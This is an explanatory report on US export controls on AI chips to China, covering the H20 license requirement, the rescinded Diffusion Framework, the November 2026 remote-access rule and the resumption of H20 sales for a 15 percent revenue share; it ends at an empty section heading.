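Many Biden administration officials had wanted to control the H20, according to Heim, but they disagreed with others in the government and ran out of time. In February 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, jointly called for controls on the chip. Somala, who had worked for the House committee on competition with China, made the technical case for controls in March.

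*The H20 Problem*, published on April 15 by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made the most detailed case against the sales. It argued that existing law probably already forbade many of them. Since 2022, BIS had required a license for even fairly ordinary chips if the seller knew they were going into a Chinese supercomputer. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system that can perform 200 petaflops at single precision (200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second), or 100 at double precision, within 41,600 cubic feet.

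The institute took the H20's speed as 74 trillion such operations per second, so about 2,700 chips would reach the limit. It estimated that they would fill about 15,300 cubic feet, well within the volume in the definition. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered $16 billion worth of H20s, or 1.33 million chips at roughly $12,000 each. To stay legal, the three companies would have had to divide them among at least 494 separate clusters, and nobody builds AI data centers that way without a special reason.

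The exact limit is less certain than the institute suggests. The figure of 74 trillion is for TF32, a shortened number format that Nvidia's chips process quickly. At full 32-bit precision, an H20 performs 44 trillion operations per second, which raises the limit to about 4,500 chips. The orders would still fill nearly 300 clusters of that size, so the institute's argument about the H20 still holds. Its claim that DeepSeek had probably broken the rule is weaker, because at full precision 2,048 H800s reach only about 137 petaflops by Nvidia's specifications, which is below the rule's threshold.

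The institute's evidence against Tencent was circumstantial. Tencent's published instructions for its Hunyuan-Large model mention H20s, but only for fine-tuning (adapting a finished model). The institute calculated that training the model on fewer than 2,700 H20s would have taken four to nine months, and inferred that Tencent had probably used more chips. Tencent had not disclosed how long the training took.

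### From a reported reprieve to a letter

On Friday, April 4, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. Feng and Allyn (2025), in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, reported on April 9 that the White House had then put planned H20 controls on hold, citing two unnamed sources who said the controls had been ready to take effect that week. One of them said the change followed a promise by Nvidia to invest in American data centers. It was unclear whether Huang had spoken to Trump at the dinner. Another source attributed delays partly to a staff shortage at BIS, which had lost senior officials in February.

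That same day, April 9, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license for the H20. On April 14 it told the company that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors dated April 15. The White House may have shelved a published rule while officials prepared to act by another route, but neither account confirms this or rules it out. Nvidia seems to have been surprised. Kahn (2025), in *Trump's restrictions on Nvidia's China sales may not be enough*, cites a Reuters report that Nvidia's sales teams had not warned Chinese customers.

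The requirement covered exports to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies headquartered in any of them. It applied to the H20 and to "any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof." The government brought back interconnect bandwidth, which BIS had dropped as a test in 2023, and added memory bandwidth, which it had not previously used to control finished AI chips. Nvidia could not get around this requirement just by cutting a chip's arithmetic speed further.

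The government said it required the license because buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. By Nvidia's account, the government did not accuse any customer of having done so. Nvidia's filing does not mention DeepSeek or the quality of Chinese chips.

Heim identifies the tool as an "is-informed" letter, which the government uses to tell a company that particular exports need a license because of a suspected risk. Under the ordinary supercomputer rule, a seller needs a license only if it knows of the forbidden use or knows that it is highly probable. The letter required a license for every H20 sale to China, whatever Nvidia knew about the customer.

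A letter is faster than a rule, which matters when a million chips are on order, but it leaves much less of a public record. When BIS revised the chip controls in 2023, it published the thresholds, explained them and answered 43 sets of comments. In April 2025, the public learned the terms because Nvidia had to tell its investors. Nvidia's filing contains no formula for a "combination" of memory and link speeds, so an outsider could not tell whether a chip slightly below the H20 on both would need a license. The Institute for Progress had recommended a letter for the immediate orders, followed by a published rule with a memory bandwidth limit that BIS could update.

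### What the requirement cost Nvidia and AMD

Nvidia first estimated a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20 chips it could no longer sell and supplies it had promised to buy. In its May quarterly results, Nvidia (2025) reported a final charge of $4.5 billion. The charge cut its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, from 71.3 to 61.0 percent.

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect. In addition to the charge, it lost $2.5 billion in sales because it could not ship the chips, and it expected to lose about $8 billion more in the following quarter. These three amounts total $15.1 billion, close to the $16 billion in reported orders. At the institute's price of $12,000 per chip, the requirement kept roughly 875,000 H20s out of China by the end of July, with the combined processing speed of about 130,000 H100s.

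Nvidia could absorb the loss. Its total revenue for the quarter was $44.1 billion, up 69 percent on the year before.

The controls also covered the MI308, a chip that Nvidia's American competitor AMD sold in China. AMD (2025) told investors in an April 16 filing to expect about $800 million in charges. The actual charges were about that much and left AMD with a second-quarter operating loss of $134 million.

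### The arguments that month

Supporters of the restriction argued mainly from the number of chips that H20 sales would add to China's supply. According to Somala, Huawei planned to make about 100,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, and 300,000 of the older 910B in 2025. The H20 orders were more than three times that total. The Institute for Progress thought Huawei might have parts for about a million 910Cs, but many of those parts came from TSMC through shell companies or from memory stockpiles that Huawei could no longer legally replenish. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Feng and Allyn that the H20 was better than many, perhaps most, of China's own chips.

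Existing US regulations treat a foreign alternative as available only if it is comparable in quality and exists in sufficient quantities to make the American control ineffective. The institute argued that there were too few 910Cs to meet the quantity requirement, and the production figures support that.

Opponents could reply that the restriction would make Huawei's chips better. Kahn pointed to Pangu Ultra, a large model that Huawei had just trained on its own Ascend chips. It was similar in size and design to Meta's Llama 3 models, though not as good as DeepSeek's latest. Around the same time, Huawei announced the Ascend 920, whose specifications gave it the same memory bandwidth as the H20 and about six times the arithmetic speed. Analysts cited in TechRadar's *Pure coincidence* thought it could fill the gap the H20 left. In April, though, nobody outside Huawei had tested the 920, and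 the company did not expect mass production until the second half of the year.

Nvidia was losing billions of dollars in sales, but the institute pointed out that the company could sell every chip it made, so canceling the Chinese orders would free factory capacity for American buyers. That argument was good for future production but weak for finished H20s, which Nvidia had designed mainly for China and now had to write off.

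Kahn also doubted that any limit on chips could contain AI for long, because the startup Prime Intellect had trained a 32-billion-parameter model on processors in 18 locations around the world. Distributed training does not give a country more chips, so it does little to weaken a limit on total sales. It is a bigger problem for the supercomputer rule, because a company that splits its chips among distant buildings may never have a "supercomputer" as the rule defines it. Kahn still thought the controls were worth having, and cited former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage's view that making it harder for China to train models was useful even if the controls could not prevent it.

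## May 2025: the Diffusion Framework is dropped, and a replacement is sought

While the Trump administration was stopping H20 sales to China, it also had to decide what to do about the Diffusion Framework, whose main requirements were due to start on May 15, 2025. On May 13, BIS announced that it would rescind the framework, write a replacement, and not enforce the new requirements in the meantime. The formal repeal came 18 months later, in a rule that mostly deals with a narrower problem, Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries.

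### The reasons BIS gave

BIS said the framework would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and hurt relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to a second tier. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS, promised to share American AI with trusted countries and keep it from adversaries, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

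The complaint about burden was a prediction, since no company had yet been required to comply, and BIS did not estimate what compliance would have cost. BIS was still taking public comments on the rule, with a deadline of May 15, when it announced the decision. The diplomatic complaint had more evidence behind it, since Morrison Foerster mentions protests from American partners and allies as well as from industry. BIS did not argue that China's manufacturing ability or the number of chips being smuggled had changed since January.

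Officials gave very little detail about the replacement. The Commerce Department had said that spring it wanted a much simpler rule that would ensure American dominance in AI, according to Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule*, an alert from the law firm Baker McKenzie, notes that BIS gave no timetable and did not say what the new rule would contain.

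### Three guidance documents

BIS published three guidance documents with the announcement. They explained how BIS interpreted existing law, without adding to it.

The first dealt with Huawei's Ascend chips, naming the 910B, 910C and 910D. It relied on General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone, American or not, to deal in an item knowing that someone broke US export rules in making or shipping it. BIS reasoned that the chips were almost certainly designed with American software or made with American equipment, so making them required a license under the foreign direct product rules. It presumed that nobody had obtained one. On that reasoning, a company anywhere that knowingly buys, finances or uses an Ascend is handling illegal goods.

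BIS put this more bluntly in its press release than in the guidance. The first version of the release said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. Within days, BIS replaced that sentence with a milder warning to industry about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including certain Ascends. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) dates the updated release to May 16.

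The legal risk hardly changed, because BIS had softened its press release but kept the legal theory behind it. On May 19, Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) still advised clients that the prohibition on using or selling the three chips applied to everyone and probably covered comparable Chinese chips.

China objected to both versions. The two governments had announced a 90-day tariff truce in Geneva on May 12, the day before BIS published the guidance. On May 19, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of undermining that agreement and said the measure was as discriminatory under the new wording as before. Two days later, it warned that anyone who carried out or helped carry out the measure might be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions. A multinational company using Ascend chips in a Chinese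 office now risked American penalties if it kept using them and Chinese penalties if it stopped to comply with the guidance.

The second document covered the use of American chips to train AI models for Chinese companies. BIS warned that a supplier might need a license to sell chips to a foreign cloud company, or to help with the training, if it knew that the model was meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Chinese customers were unlikely to disclose such a purpose. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial rentals, so a data center in Malaysia could still host a Chinese company's chatbot.

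The third listed warning signs that a buyer might be passing chips on to China. They included a customer that had not bought such chips before the October 2022 controls, and a data center that could not show it had the power and cooling for the servers it had ordered. Crowell & Moring advised companies to update their internal checks accordingly, since BIS could treat a failure to do so as an aggravating factor in an enforcement case.

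In 2024 the Commerce Department had already opened an investigation into possible chip diversion involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company that ran Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers for Chinese customers. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. These dates come from a later government statement quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

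### An unenforced rule that stayed on the books

A regulation published in the Federal Register remains law until the agency publishes another to remove it, so a press release could not rescind the framework. Crowell & Moring told clients that BIS had "formally rescinded" it on May 13, while Baker McKenzie more accurately wrote that BIS had initiated a rescission. Until November 2026, the printed regulations still required a license, or one of the framework's exceptions, to send an H100 to Brazil, and an exporter who shipped one without either was relying on BIS's promise not to enforce the rule.

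That promise was enough for most sales, but it caused a problem with an older requirement that the framework had absorbed. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China had needed a license to receive controlled chips anywhere in the world. The January 2025 framework required everyone to have a license for the top class of chips, such as the H100. That made a separate provision for Chinese buyers of those chips redundant, so BIS moved it into the new worldwide requirement. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement.

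An exporter could read BIS's announcement to mean that the restriction on Chinese-owned buyers had lapsed too. For a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore that wanted Nvidia's Blackwell chips, this had been the only restriction on the sale, because Singapore was not among the countries that had needed licenses before the framework. Oddly, the doubt affected only the faster chips. BIS had left the provision for slower ones, those in the notification zone of the 2023 rule, where it was.

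The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered the question on May 31, 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It explained that the license requirement for Chinese-owned buyers was older than the framework and that the promise not to enforce covered only what the framework had added, so exporters should have been applying for licenses all along. This is a sensible reading of what officials had meant, since nobody in May 2025 had proposed letting Chinese companies buy Blackwell chips through their foreign subsidiaries. That reading was less obvious from the text, and BIS took more than a year to state it explicitly.

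Trump administration officials disagreed about whether there had ever been a gap, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Tech Times suggests that Chinese firms may have used the gap to buy Blackwell chips without licenses. It says the gap lasted 18 months, but the two announcements were only about twelve and a half months apart. BIS also told legitimate data center operators that, until further notice, the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing chips they already had, so any chips that did get through could stay in use.

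### A draft replacement

The administration issued no replacement rule in 2025. It instead negotiated individual deals, notably with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. On February 26, 2026, the White House office that reviews regulations listed a pending rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" on its website, and Reuters identified this rule as the replacement.

Reporters soon learned what the draft contained. It would have required American permission for virtually all AI chip exports, to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Larger installations would have faced stricter terms. The table combines Reuters' account with Bloomberg's, as relayed in Capital Brief's *US drafts rules requiring American approval for all AI chip exports worldwide*. The GB300 was then Nvidia's latest chip.

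| Size of purchase | Reported terms |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 GB300s | A fairly simple review |
| Larger clusters | Clearance in advance, with possible conditions such as disclosing the business model or admitting US inspectors |
| Up to 100,000 chips | Assurances from the buyer's government to Washington |
| 200,000 chips or more | Investment in American AI, security commitments, or both |

Accounts of the draft differ on the conditions for the largest purchases. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters on March 5 that officials were considering requiring investment in US data centers *or* security guarantees. Bloomberg reported that only allies that made strict security commitments *and* matching investments would get approval, and that the size threshold applied to chips owned by one company in one country. The draft did not say how much investment would count as matching.

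These allowances were large. A GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, or 3.8 times that of an H100, so 200,000 GB300s equal roughly 760,000 H100s. That is about 15 times what the framework had allotted a middle-group country for ordinary licenses over three years. TrendForce, a market research firm, compares the level with Nscale, a British data center company that planned to supply about 200,000 processors. Few projects anywhere were that big in early 2026.

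The draft was stricter than the framework in other ways. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* notes that the 18 favored allies would have lost their special position, because any order above 1,000 GB300s would have needed clearance regardless of destination. The framework had also never required a buyer to invest in the United States. Its conditions were about security, whereas an investment condition gives Washington something in return for the sale without making chips harder to smuggle.

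The Commerce Department confirmed part of this in a post on X on March 5. It described internal discussions about formalizing the approach it had taken with the two Gulf states, both of which had agreed to invest in the United States. It denied that it was returning to the framework, which it called burdensome.

On March 13 the department withdrew the draft. The website gave no explanation, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), and an official said only that the rule had only ever been a draft and that any discussions had been preliminary. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected differing views within the administration about how to lead in AI while protecting national security. That is one unnamed person's inference, but it is consistent with the department's public defense of the idea eight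 days earlier.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS released the next rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule is 132 pages long, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Like the framework, it is an interim final rule, and BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027. It uses "super intelligence" throughout where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order had changed the government's terminology.

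#### Renting chips

Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips abroad because of how BIS defined an export. In 2009 it issued an opinion that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A data center in Johor could therefore run a Chinese laboratory's training job on chips that could not legally be exported to China.

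BIS has now narrowed that opinion. It still does not require a license for the rental itself, but anyone who exports or transfers a controlled chip needs one if they know the chip is going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. BIS will review applications case by case.

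Morrison Foerster give the threshold for "significant" as 12 million TPP. At 15,824 for each H100, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

So a data center can rent about 760 H100s to Chinese customers before the requirement applies. The threshold is lower for newer chips, at about 330 B200s or 200 GB300s. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72, so renting out a third full rack would trigger the requirement.

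Training a frontier model would take far more than 758 H100s. At 40 percent of their advertised speed, they would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the framework had controlled model weights. They would still be useful, since they could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 in about five months.

BIS counts "linked" data centers together so that companies can't avoid the limit on each one simply by using several. Data centers are linked if they are networked to share resources and balance workloads as a single whole. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s at each of five unconnected sites would apparently stay under the threshold. It could not easily use all 3,500 for one training run, which needs fast connections between chips, but it could use them to serve customers or run many smaller experiments. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider submitting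 comments on both the threshold and the method of adding up sites.

The requirement also applies to chips already abroad. If a Thai operator bought 2,000 H100s to serve local banks and later rented half of them to a Chinese laboratory, it would need a license for the change, even though no chip had moved. Operators already providing this much computing power to Chinese customers have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, which is understandable because BIS had for years treated the rental of computing power as outside its rules.

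BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user, saying that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters a good deal to Chinese companies with large foreign audiences, especially ByteDance. Its limits are hard to enforce, because the same chips can rank videos one week and train a language model the next, and only the operator and the customer can easily tell how they are being used.

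BIS said the purpose was to stop Chinese companies from training and running advanced models that could support China's military and intelligence services, for example in weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. BIS had expressed a similar concern in its May 2025 guidance, but that applied only if a supplier knew that a model was meant for weapons or military intelligence. Now the supplier needs a license because of the customer's nationality and the amount of computing power, whatever the model is for, unless it is a recommender system.

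#### Five countries

The second main part requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS describes as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS also restored the license requirements that had applied before the framework, including those for the Gulf states.

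Companies with American parents are exempt in the five countries if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says these reports are monthly. BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further license requirements or a lower standing in the American export control system.

A smaller change affects chip factories and packaging companies. Since January 2025, they have had to presume that any advanced processor they make is a restricted data center chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS has now removed some of the ways to rebut that presumption when the designer is in a country to which exports of such chips require a license. This is meant to prevent a Chinese designer from ordering advanced chips through a company in a country such as Singapore.

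#### Who wrote it

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan.

The announcement came after a difficult week for the Commerce Department. Jensen Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said publicly that Commerce was late in restricting sales to Megaspeed. When asked about this on the day the rule came out, Trump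 suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. Trump left that day for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. The Commerce and Justice departments responded in a joint statement that Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and that Nvidia had stopped selling to it in June 2025.

Before the rule came out that Monday, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that the department was completing it and that it might help officials answer their critics. BIS had first asked for comments on remote access in October 2023, and the House had since passed a bill to extend export controls to it. The Megaspeed affair may have affected the rule's timing and who got credit for it, but the idea was at least three years old.

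### How the new rule differs from the framework

The same document formally repealed most of the Diffusion Framework, including the worldwide license requirement and the control on model weights, which was the only part with a threshold that adjusted automatically.

BIS kept two parts of the framework. The first is an exception that lets companies send controlled chips abroad for development, production and storage. Without it, the repeal would have disrupted the industry's supply chain. The second is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. The new controls depend on that reach because TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan.

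| | Diffusion Framework (January 2025) | New rule (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Where chips like the H100 need a license | Everywhere, with many exceptions | The countries covered before the framework, plus five more |
| Limits on quantity | By buyer, company and country | No national allocations |
| American companies building abroad | Limits on the share of their chips in each region | Exempt in the five countries if exporters report |
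| Chinese companies renting chips abroad | Allowed, except to train the largest models | License needed above 12 million TPP |
| Weights of closed models | License needed above 10²⁶ training operations | No control |

For most of the world, the new rule is much less restrictive. Poland and Switzerland, which the framework had put in its middle group, can buy as many chips as Nvidia will sell them, on the same terms as Germany. BIS now concentrates on whether Chinese companies will get or use the chips, and no longer tries to decide how much computing power each country should have.

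Under the framework, the hypothetical American cloud company that wanted to put 60,000 H100-equivalents in Johor could have installed only about 45,000 unless it also expanded elsewhere. Now it can install all 60,000 without a license, provided the exporter files its reports and the company rents no more than about 760 H100s' worth to Chinese customers. The change may help the company less than it appears to, because those customers were much of the reason for building in Malaysia.

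A Malaysian company with the same plan must apply for a license. Before November 2026 it could in practice have bought the chips without one, and under the framework it could have sought a vetted status covering all its purchases up to a ceiling. Like the framework, the new rule gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, but it does so more simply. Its exemption also treats large and small American companies alike, which removes one of the main objections to the framework.

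The change also fits poorly with BIS's objection in May 2025 that the framework offended dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. The new list offends fewer governments but singles them out more directly. The framework put Singapore in the same middle group as Switzerland and never accused it of being a smuggling risk. The five governments can at least see what the complaint is, but BIS has not said what level of diversion counts as normal or what a country would have to do to get off the list.

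## July and August 2025: H20 sales resume for a share of revenue

On July 14, 2025, three months after the government stopped H20 sales to China, Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the chip there again and that officials had assured it they would grant the licenses. BIS kept the April license requirement and changed only how it decided the applications. AMD also expected to resume sales of its MI308, according to Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025).

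The main reasons officials gave for the reversal were that the H20 was an old chip, that selling it would keep Chinese developers on American technology, that Huawei would otherwise take the market, and that the licenses were part of a bargain over rare-earth magnets. In August, Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

### From the assurance to the licenses

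Jensen Huang met Trump in Washington shortly before Nvidia's announcement. The Sun (Malaysia), citing the Financial Times, reported that Trump changed his mind about the April restriction after Huang lobbied him in person.

The licenses took another 25 days. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in the company's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the government began reviewing applications only in late July. Huang saw Trump again on August 6, and BIS issued the first licenses on August 8. The South China Morning Post reported that it was unclear how many licenses there were, which customers they covered or how much Nvidia could sell.

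The payment became public over the weekend, and Trump described the negotiation at a press conference on Monday, August 11. Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025) quotes his account, in which Huang asked to sell the H20 and Trump replied, "I want you to pay us as a country something." Trump asked for 20 percent and they settled on 15. An unnamed US official said the same terms applied to AMD. Some career staff at BIS, including lawyers, learned of the arrangement from the news.

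### Rare earths, Geneva and London

Rare earths are a group of metals, some of which go into the strong permanent magnets that many factories need. China refines 91 percent of the world's rare earths, according to Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy. In early April 2025, Beijing retaliated against Trump's tariffs by requiring export licenses for seven of these metals and for magnets containing dysprosium or terbium, two of the seven. Exporters had to declare the final user before shipping. Licenses were slow to arrive, and China's magnet shipments to the United States fell to 46 tons in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s Magnet Exports to US Hit Six-Month High After Truce* (2025).

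The United States and China announced a tariff truce in Geneva on May 12. China promised to suspend or remove its non-tariff countermeasures, and American officials thought this covered its rare-earth controls. CSIS's *London Calling* reports that Beijing disagreed, arguing that those controls dealt with military uses of the minerals. Beijing was also angry about the BIS guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips. In late May, the United States responded with new controls on jet engines, ethane and chip-design software, and said it would revoke the visas of Chinese students. Trump and Xi spoke by telephone on June 5, and their negotiators met in London four days later.

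As the London talks opened, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said Washington would ease some export controls once China agreed to release rare earths. He ruled out easing controls on the "very, very high end Nvidia stuff", including the H20, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Offers to Lift Some Chip Controls* (2025). On June 11, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a Senate subcommittee, "There is no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths." Asked whether the administration planned to give China more access to advanced chips, he said it had done the opposite by restricting the H20, as Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China’s Critical Minerals* (2025) reports.

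The two governments confirmed a deal on June 26 but did not publish the text. According to terms CSIS pieced together from official statements, China would speed up its reviews of rare-earth licenses, and the United States would reverse its recent export controls and keep admitting Chinese students. By July 3, the Commerce Department had told the main suppliers of chip-design software that they could sell to China again, according to The Strategist's *US alters tech policy, puts chips on the table*. Magnet shipments to the United States had already recovered to 353 tons in June, according to Kitco's *China's exports of rare earth magnets to the US surge in June* (2025), and they reached 619 tons in July.

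Both sides had therefore begun to carry out the announced terms before Nvidia said anything about new licenses, and those terms did not mention the H20.

### What officials said about the H20

Three senior officials explained the decision in interviews on July 15. Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025) quotes Bessent and David Sacks, and Rabello's *Lutnick* (2025) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Pekingnology's *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (2025) includes remarks Lutnick made to Reuters the same day. The table lists these statements with earlier and later ones.

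| Date (2025) | Official | How good the H20 was | Why the government blocked or sold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Hassett | "very, very high end" | Not on offer in the London talks |
| June 11 | Bessent | "a very upper-end chip" | No trade of chips for rare earths |
| July 15 | Bessent | Huawei and others "already have an equivalent chip" | The restriction was "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London" |
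| July 15 | Lutnick | Nvidia's "fourth best" | To get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack"; also part of "the trade deal with the magnets" |
| July 15 | Sacks | "a heavily deprecated chip" | "part of the overall trade negotiation" |
| August 11 | Trump | "obsolete" | China already has it in a "different form" |

#### An old chip

Officials called the H20 high-end when defending the restriction, then old when defending the sales. Each description has some basis, since the chip reads its memory faster than the H100 but is slow at arithmetic. But the chip did not change between June 11 and July 15, and officials cited no new test of it in their July statements.

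Bessent came closest to naming a test when he said the government would approve sales if it judged that Chinese manufacturers already had an equivalent chip. He suggested that they did. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) disagreed in a July 18 letter to Lutnick, writing that the H20 "significantly outperforms" anything Huawei and other Chinese companies could make. It also reminded Lutnick that he had said at his confirmation hearing that the United States must stop China from "using our tools to compete with us."

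In April, the government had said it restricted the H20 because buyers might use it in a Chinese supercomputer. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) argued that the restriction would have done little to prevent this if China already had an equal chip. They concluded that the administration had misled the public about its purpose in either April or July.

#### Keeping China dependent

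Lutnick told CNBC that China was "more than capable" of building its own chips, and argued that the United States should stay a step ahead so that Chinese companies would keep buying American ones, according to Quartz.

The plan to sell H20s in China relies on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, because Chinese programmers who keep writing for it will find it harder to switch to Huawei. Washington also keeps some leverage, since it can slow or stop the supply later. The chip has to be good enough to win customers in China without letting them catch up with American laboratories.

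The April restriction had already damaged this plan. Chinese companies had placed orders worth about $16 billion and then lost their supplier within days, which gave them a good reason to keep a Chinese supplier, even an inferior one. The plan also depended on the Chinese government letting companies buy the chips, and China was already investing heavily in alternatives. Fortune (2025) described Washington's choice as restricting chips to slow China for a while, at the risk of making it self-sufficient, or selling them and hoping that China never invested in alternatives.

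Making China dependent on American chips would also give it more computing power for as long as the strategy worked, a drawback missing from the talk of addiction. The leverage is worth having only if Washington is willing to use it before China no longer needs the chips.

#### Taking the market from Huawei

Sacks told CNBC that it was important to take market share from Huawei (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). Bessent warned of a "digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's program of building infrastructure abroad, in which Chinese chips would replace American ones around the world. Nvidia made a similar comparison with 5G mobile networks, where it said the United States had lost its lead.

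In the short run, H20 sales could have the opposite effect outside China. Huawei could not make enough chips for its home market in 2025, so each H20 that a Chinese company bought might free an Ascend chip for export. The argument is stronger over several years, if lost sales at home slow Huawei's progress.

#### How the reasons conflict

The claim that Huawei had an equivalent chip undermines two of the other reasons for the sales. If Huawei had one, the H20 would add little to what China could do, but Chinese developers would have less reason to depend on Nvidia, and Beijing would have less reason to make concessions for the H20 in trade talks. If the H20 was a step ahead, as Lutnick wanted, both reasons make sense, but the sales would have given China something it could not make.

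Officials could have reconciled some of this. CUDA might lead Chinese buyers to prefer Nvidia even if Huawei's hardware were just as good. Huawei might also have had an equally good chip but too few units. In that case, though, H20 sales would still have added a lot to China's total computing power, which had been the main objection in April.

### Was the H20 part of the magnet deal?

China's commerce ministry contradicted Lutnick on July 18. In Pekingnology's translation, the ministry said that the United States had "reciprocally lifted" the restrictions discussed in London in early July, and had since "taken the initiative" to allow H20 sales. Because the ministry openly described an exchange of concessions but left the H20 out of it, its statement is more persuasive than a general denial would have been. The ministry also complained again about the Ascend guidance, which Washington had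 not withdrawn.

The June statements support the Chinese account. Hassett excluded the H20 from the London talks on the day they began, and Bessent denied any exchange of chips for rare earths two days later. On July 15, Bessent said that the government had used the H20 restriction in both sets of talks. He was asked again that day about a quid pro quo and said, "I think it was all part of a mosaic."

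The timing of the magnet shipments does not settle whether China traded them for H20 sales. Shipments rose more than sevenfold in June, before anyone announced new H20 licenses, but China could have delivered its side of a bargain first. A private understanding is also possible, because neither government released the London text. American officials had a reason to keep such an understanding quiet in June, when senators were asking about it, and Beijing may not have wanted to admit that it had traded magnets for a chip it was telling its companies to avoid.

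Washington may have offered the H20 as a goodwill gesture to keep the magnets coming, without making it a term of the deal. That would fit both accounts. Washington had a continuing reason to make such a gesture, since China had only agreed to process licenses faster and could slow them again. The White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025) extended the two governments' tariff truce for 90 days from August 12 and repeated China's Geneva promise about non-tariff countermeasures. No official has described the H20 decision in quite this way.

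American officials had now said publicly that a national security control was negotiable. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, said that export controls had never been up for negotiation when she served under presidents of both parties. Export Compliance Daily's *Trump's Export Deals With Nvidia, AMD Could Expand to Other Firms* (2025) reported that she expected Beijing to press for more. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, said China had sought this for more than 40 years. He thought allies would now wonder why they should restrict their own sales to China, such as those of chipmaking equipment, if Washington was prepared to trade away its restrictions.

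CSIS saw a related change even before the H20 decision, when Washington imposed controls on design software and jet engines in May and lifted them within weeks, apparently having intended from the start to bargain with them. The H20 restriction lasted three months, although Washington had stated in its April letter that it would last indefinitely.

### The 15 percent payment

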